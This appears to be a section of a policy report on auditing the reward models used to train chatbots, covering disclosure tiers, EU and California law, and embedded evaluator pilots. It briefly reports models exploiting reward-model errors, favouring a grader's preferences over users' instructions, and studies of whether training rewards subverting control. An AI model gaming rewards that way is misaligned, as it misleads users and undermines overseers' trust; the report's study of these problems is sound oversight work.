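Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for such work. The second promise matters because a company can end an audit without going to court, by closing the researcher's account.

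The proposal asks companies not to decide alone who counts as a genuine researcher, since they could favour their friends. Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers, and those who lost access could appeal. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its protection for security researchers to some academic work on model safety, though the scope remained unclear.

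A company's general promise to protect safety testing might not cover the methods in this report. Most safety testers ask a model questions and record the answers, while building a surrogate means training another model on those answers. A useful promise would have to mention this training. It could limit the number of queries, require auditors to register and forbid them to train a chatbot on the surrogate. It should also let them send matched pairs without triggering the systems that look for copying.

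A safe harbour protects only researchers who can already send queries. It would make it safer for them to study the chatbots, but it would not give them scores from a private reward model.

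## Disclosures that would make outside audits useful to regulators

A safe harbour wouldn't provide access to private reward models, but a regulator may have the power to demand it. What the regulator should ask for depends on the decision it has to make.

### Three decisions and the evidence they need

A regulator may have to decide whether a company's claim about its training objective is true, for example that accuracy counts for much more than user approval. To check this, the regulator needs the full list of reward signals, the weight of each, and any later adjustments, such as Nvidia's bonus for short answers. It also needs evidence that the company trained its chatbot with this formula, which spot checks of the training log could provide.

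The weights alone can mislead. Suppose the formula is

reward = 0.8 × accuracy score + 0.2 × approval score

and that two answers to the same prompt typically differ by 0.1 in accuracy score and by 1.0 in approval score. The difference in accuracy then changes the reward by 0.08, and the difference in approval changes it by 0.20. User approval has 2.5 times as much influence, although its weight is only a quarter as large. The company should therefore also report how much each score varies between answers to the same prompt.

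Complaints about a chatbot's behaviour raise a different question: did the company reward it? If the complaint is about flattery, an auditor should measure how the full reward treats flattery in matched pairs, and whether the policy flatters more than the baseline did. The two results together narrow down the cause:

| | Policy flatters more than the baseline | Policy flatters no more than the baseline |
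|---|---|---|
| Reward favours flattery | The reward is a likely cause | The reward for flattery was too weak to matter, or the policy had too few flattering answers to learn from |
| Reward does not favour flattery | The reward may favour something that goes with flattery, such as confidence, or the auditor has not seen all of it | The flattery probably comes from earlier training or the system prompt |

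If the company also discloses β, the auditor can check whether the measured reward is large enough to explain the behaviour. With a reward gap of 0.2 and β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, the odds of flattery should rise by a factor of 7.4. If samples from the two models show a rise by a factor of 50, the reward gap needed to explain it is 0.1 × log 50, or 0.39, and the company's account leaves about 0.19 of that unexplained. A rise smaller than predicted may only mean that training stopped early, but a much larger one needs an explanation. This check could also expose a decoy reward model.

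A company that has admitted a problem will usually announce a fix, and the regulator may have to decide whether it worked. The auditor can run the same matched pairs through the old and new reward models to see whether the preference has gone. Even if it has, the chatbot may not have improved. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, but the next model still mentioned them more often than the previous one. Sodhi and colleagues write that it is unclear how reliably developers can remove an unwanted preference by editing a rubric. They recommend training a policy against the edited rubric, then checking the targeted behaviour and looking for new faults.

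The auditor should therefore also put the same questions to the old and new chatbots. If 20% of the old version's answers were flattering, the auditor needs about 200 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, and about 900 from each for the same chance of detecting a fall to 15%. Companies would have to keep withdrawn versions available for auditors to test.

### What each disclosure would settle

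The table lists the disclosures that would help most with these decisions.

| Disclosure | Uncertainty it removes | Who needs to see it | Cost or risk to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on inputs the auditor picks | Whether the reward model favours a suspected quality | The auditor | Very low: a few hundred scores |
| Query access | What else it favours, and whether a surrogate's findings hold | Vetted researchers | Low computing cost, but makes copying possible |
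| Paired samples from baseline and policy | Whether training changed the behaviour | Vetted researchers | Low, though the baseline may give unsafe answers |
| β and the weights of the reward's parts | How strongly the company rewarded something | The regulator and its auditor | A few numbers that competitors would like to have |
| The reward model's underlying model | Which preferences the reward model may have inherited | The auditor | None if the model is public; otherwise a trade secret |
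| Rater instructions and data summaries | Whether a bias came from the instructions, the raters or the choice of answers | The public for the instructions; the auditor for detailed summaries | Some work, and care with raters' privacy |
| A version log | Whether the scores, the chatbot and the announced fix belong together | The regulator; the public for dates | Record-keeping |
| Supervised access to weights | Whether the other disclosures came from the real model | A small team of auditors | High: secure premises and staff time |

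The disclosure in the first row is the most useful relative to how much it reveals. An auditor who sends 200 matched pairs needs only 400 scores, and a competitor could learn very little about the rest of the model from them. The auditor has to choose the inputs, since a company could otherwise leave out the pairs that show a bias. Query access also lets auditors follow up on surprising results, but JudgeStealer's results suggest that a few hundred queries are enough to make a rough copy of the model. Contracts should therefore say what researchers may do with the scores.

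Samples from the baseline are harder to release than samples from the chatbot, because the baseline has not finished its safety training. The company could remove dangerous prompts or have auditors read the answers on its premises. An auditor investigating one habit needs hundreds of answers from each model, far fewer than the 50,000 pairs that Beigi and colleagues used to recover a whole reward.

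A single value of β may not exist, because each training stage can have its own penalty and some have none. For each stage, the company should report the reward signals and the value of β, or say that it used no penalty. An auditor can then tell whether the textbook formula applies.

If a company built its reward model on a public language model, an auditor who knows which one can build a surrogate on the same model. If the base model is private, the company could use it to score the auditor's test words before and after reward training, which would show whether a preference was there from the start.

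Rater instructions can show whether a bias was company policy. If the company told raters to prefer confident answers, a bias towards confidence was policy. If it told them to mark flattery down and the reward model still favours it, the bias has another cause, which a good summary of the preference data can help to find. Suppose one answer was clearly more flattering in 4,000 of the company's preference pairs, and raters chose that answer in 2,600 of them. The reward model could have learned to favour flattery from that 65% preference. If raters chose it in only 2,000, or half, the auditor should look at the underlying model or at other qualities that go with flattery.

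A version log should record when and in which training runs the company used each reward model, along with every change to the weights of the reward signals. With such a log, a regulator would have known within days that the GPT-4o update included a new signal based on thumbs-up ratings. The company can add a cryptographic commitment to each entry.

### What present law asks for

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring this information. Its Annex XI lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, including the main design choices, the training methods, the origin of the data and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A regulator could reasonably read that phrase as covering the reward signals and their weights. But a company could also answer that it trains its model to be helpful and honest, which would be useless to an auditor.

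The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, makes it easier for companies to answer vaguely. Companies that follow the code can record the information on a standard form, which calls for a general description of the training stages and of what the model is designed to optimise for. The form's example mentions training on human preferences to make a model more useful, but not what those preferences favoured. For the most capable models, the code also calls for a description of how the company intends the model to behave and which principles take priority. An auditor can test the model against that description, but it doesn't show what the company rewarded.

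Outside researchers have no right to read the Annex XI documents. The company provides them on request to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, which must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter set of information, which leaves out what the model is designed to optimise for.

If documents are not enough to assess whether a company complies, the Act lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This could provide several of the disclosures in the table. However, the provision covers access to the general-purpose model, and it is unclear whether that includes a separate reward model used to train it.

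Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is more useful to researchers but covers fewer companies. It applies to very large platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates individually. Regulators can require these services to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Vetted researchers can also apply for data to study systemic risks, such as harm to public health or elections. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

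A researcher could try to use Article 40 to obtain reward scores from a designated service that includes a chatbot. The researcher would have to show why the scores matter for a systemic risk. The company could ask for changes to the request on the grounds of security or trade secrets, and would then have to propose another way to provide suitable data. This is a sensible procedure for disputes over reward models, but most of what a chatbot does has no obvious link to the risks listed in the law.

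California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, concerns catastrophic risks, such as an AI system contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this usually wouldn't cover a false statement about whether a company rewarded its model for flattery. General consumer protection law may cover such a statement, but it doesn't require companies to let researchers check it.

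None of these three laws expressly requires a company to score an auditor's inputs with its reward model or to provide matching samples from the baseline. Access to the most useful evidence therefore depends on how regulators interpret their general powers or on what companies volunteer. OpenAI, for example, voluntarily disclosed its ARGO rubrics, which identify specific faults in its own reward models.

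Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse by at least one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they publish about their models. The average was about 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also changed the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index's original criteria included whether a developer describes the objective of each training stage. A company could earn that point by saying it trained on human preferences, so even a high score wouldn't mean outsiders could check a reward.

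### The case for more than query access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors can't audit a system rigorously just by sending inputs and reading outputs. With only this access, they can't examine the system's parts separately and may mistake a misleading explanation for the real cause of an answer. The paper calls for white-box access, which lets auditors inspect a model's weights and internal activity and train it further. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company built the system, such as its code, data, documentation and internal test results.

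The case for outside-the-box access is stronger for questions about rewards. A chatbot's weights reflect all its training combined, and no known method can reliably separate the effects of different reward signals. The company's records can show which signals it used and when. The training data also seems to have mattered more than the weights in Anthropic's auditing game. Marks and colleagues later found that the fastest team could have used a simpler search of the data instead of a sparse autoencoder.

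An auditor can measure the reward directly by querying the reward model, whereas querying the finished chatbot reveals little about it. Access to the reward model's weights becomes important when the auditor suspects that the company has provided a substitute for the real model, or wants to use gradients to search for high-scoring answers.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release, although some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when a company uses the model internally. Evaluators present during training could also see which rewards the company was using, instead of inferring them afterwards.

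### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Under earlier terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report using only the report itself, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. It did not block or redact anything.

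OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what these organisations may see, depending on the task: model checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and documentation. The list doesn't mention reward models, though source code and training data could reveal a lot about them.

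The table shows how close each arrangement comes to an audit of the reward.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access that bears on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access, which could include reward models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes made during training |
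| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's outputs during training and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flawed rewards | Transcripts from earlier training runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The models' internal activity |

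Apollo Research has the most relevant task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. One of the team's four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control, and answering it probably requires knowing what earned a high reward. If the team gets the reward scores as well as the training data, it could run the kind of audit described here on one narrow subject. Apollo plans a separate public report on training incentives.

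METR's study of OpenAI's largest training run could also separate faults the reward encouraged from those the model already had, if the records include each output's reward. METR could then look for bad behaviour that earned high scores. It is unclear from the published description whether rewards will come with the promised checkpoints and outputs.

The evaluators in the five arrangements look mainly for behaviour that could make AI systems dangerous or uncontrollable, and none of the arrangements is a general audit of a reward model. A regulator that wants to know whether a company rewarded flattery or political bias would need to commission separate work.

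### How much evaluators may publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks of access from early December 2026 to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing else, and it must approve the staff who take part. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level access.

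Transluce's terms with OpenAI bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has not released its reward models, so on a literal reading the ban would cover them, which would be a serious obstacle to an audit. OpenAI could remove this obstacle by allowing evaluators to publish findings about reward models used to train a released chatbot.

Redactions are the other problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it had faced these redactions, and its report includes a table of important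 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it. That may be hard to avoid, but METR says the redacted evidence often allowed several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different view. A report on rewards would probably have similar redactions, since Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. A regulator should receive the full version. Under Transluce's agreement, the unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which provides oversight but is not a public authority.

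Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. If an employee said that a reward model gives higher scores to responses with compliments, Apollo could easily confirm it independently, provided it could submit pairs of responses that differ only in whether they include a compliment.

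NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to the right people matters a great deal in an audit of rewards, because a company may have changed a weight for reasons that appear only in a conversation. OpenAI's assessors can at least ask to speak to staff who are not already on the approved list.

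The companies also choose their own evaluators. Some experts who worry about this told Reuters that, without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict, even if nobody asks for a softer report. A regulator would remove much of that pressure by appointing the auditor or picking one from an independent list.

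### Trade secrets

The companies' first objection is that disclosure would help their rivals. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators could take what they learned to a competitor. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

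This concern is legitimate for some rows of the table. A rival that knew exactly how a leading company weights its reward signals could save months of experiments, and it could also learn something from the penalty settings. It would gain much less from learning that a compliment raises the score by a third as much as a correct answer does. Auditors can usually publish findings of that kind without revealing the formula.

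Some of these secrets may also be less valuable than companies suggest. Nvidia published the reward formula for Nemotron 3 Nano and released the reward model, which shows that a company can describe a reward in detail and still compete. However, Nvidia has less to lose from helping other model developers because it earns most of its money from chips.

Disclosure is hardest when crucial intellectual property overlaps with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which a person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters can happen. To determine whether accuracy outweighs approval, for example, an auditor has to see the weights. The auditor can still publish the answer while the regulator keeps the numbers confidential.

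### Gaming a published reward

A company that knows the matched pairs in advance could game the audit by training its reward model to score those pairs equally without removing its wider preference. Auditors should therefore keep their test items private and write new ones for each audit. They can still publish the method and a few examples.

Publishing a real reward model's errors also carries a risk, because companies train language models on text from the internet. A chatbot trained on a detailed report of those errors could conceivably learn how to earn high scores without giving good answers, much as a model did from invented documents in Anthropic's auditing game.

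The experiment is also somewhat reassuring, because Marks and colleagues found that the model exploited the errors about as often after reading the documents as before. The rate rose substantially only when they then trained the model to exploit the errors. But ordinary reinforcement learning can also reward such exploitation by accident. Apollo Research reports that, in its joint work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training progressed.

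The best protection is for the company to fix an error before the auditor publishes the details. Security researchers commonly work this way, telling the company about a flaw and publishing after an agreed period. An auditor could at first publish only that a reward model gives flattery higher scores. Once the company has replaced the model, the auditor could release the exact phrases that raised those scores. The waiting period needs a fixed end, or a company could prevent publication by never replacing the model.

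This objection doesn't justify keeping the reward's general aims secret. Companies already tell models and users, in published documents, what good behaviour looks like. If a chatbot becomes more accurate because it has learned that the reward favours accuracy, nobody is harmed.

### Security

Some information about rewards could help people attack AI systems. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a recovered safety reward can be misused. Auditors should therefore handle scores for dangerous requests more carefully than scores for flattery or length, and need not publish a surrogate that covers such requests.

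Evaluators can also become targets. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key it used to run public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that held scores from several companies' private reward models would be a much more attractive target.

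Good working habits reduce the risk. METR (2026) refers to unreleased models it tests by codenames, even in internal discussions, and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. For the most sensitive material, it is safer to keep the reward model and training data on the company's own computers. The auditor then sends in test pairs and receives only the resulting averages and uncertainty ranges.

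However, a company can more easily substitute a decoy when the audit runs on machines it controls. The auditor therefore needs an independent way to check that the model is the real one, such as the commitments and proofs described earlier or a comparison with the chatbot's behaviour. Security is a good reason to supervise access to weights, but not to refuse all access.

### Tiered access

These objections are much stronger against some disclosures than others, so a regulator doesn't have to choose between full publication and secrecy. Casper and colleagues likewise argue that companies can combine secure facilities, technical controls and legal agreements to give auditors deep access with less risk of leaks. For reward models, four levels of disclosure would be enough.

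| Who gets access | What they get | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Rater instructions, a list of reward signals in order of influence, dates of major changes and audit findings | Auditors withhold exact weights and test items |
| Vetted researchers | Scores on their own inputs, and samples from the baseline and policy | Registration, query limits and a ban on training chatbots with the scores |
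| The regulator and its appointed auditor | β, weights, detailed data summaries and the full version log | A legal duty of confidentiality |
| A small team on the company's premises | The reward model's weights, the training log and scores for dangerous requests | Supervision, security checks and limits on working for rivals |

An independent body should decide who counts as a vetted researcher. Public authorities already do this for platform data under the Digital Services Act, and an AI law could borrow that procedure. Vetted researchers would also need safe harbour protections.

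A company should be able to ask an auditor to remove trade secrets from the public version of an audit report, but not findings that merely embarrass it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI makes this distinction. The auditor should be free to say how much each redaction weakens the evidence, as METR did, and the regulator should be able to overrule the company's redactions after reading the full text.

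The levels would also let a regulator start with the evidence that is easiest to get. If it received many complaints that a chatbot agrees with users' false beliefs about medicine, it could first ask the company to have its reward model score 200 matched pairs of answers written by doctors and researchers, with one answer in each pair correcting the user and the other not. If the answers that agree with the user tend to score higher, the regulator could then ask for the weights of the reward signals and for samples from the baseline and policy to find out whether the chatbot learned this preference.

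If the scores favour correction but the chatbot still agrees with users much more often than its baseline did, the regulator should ask for the version log and the remaining reward signals. It would need to send a team to inspect the weights and the training log only if those records did not explain the mismatch, or if the auditor had reason to doubt that the company had provided the real scores.
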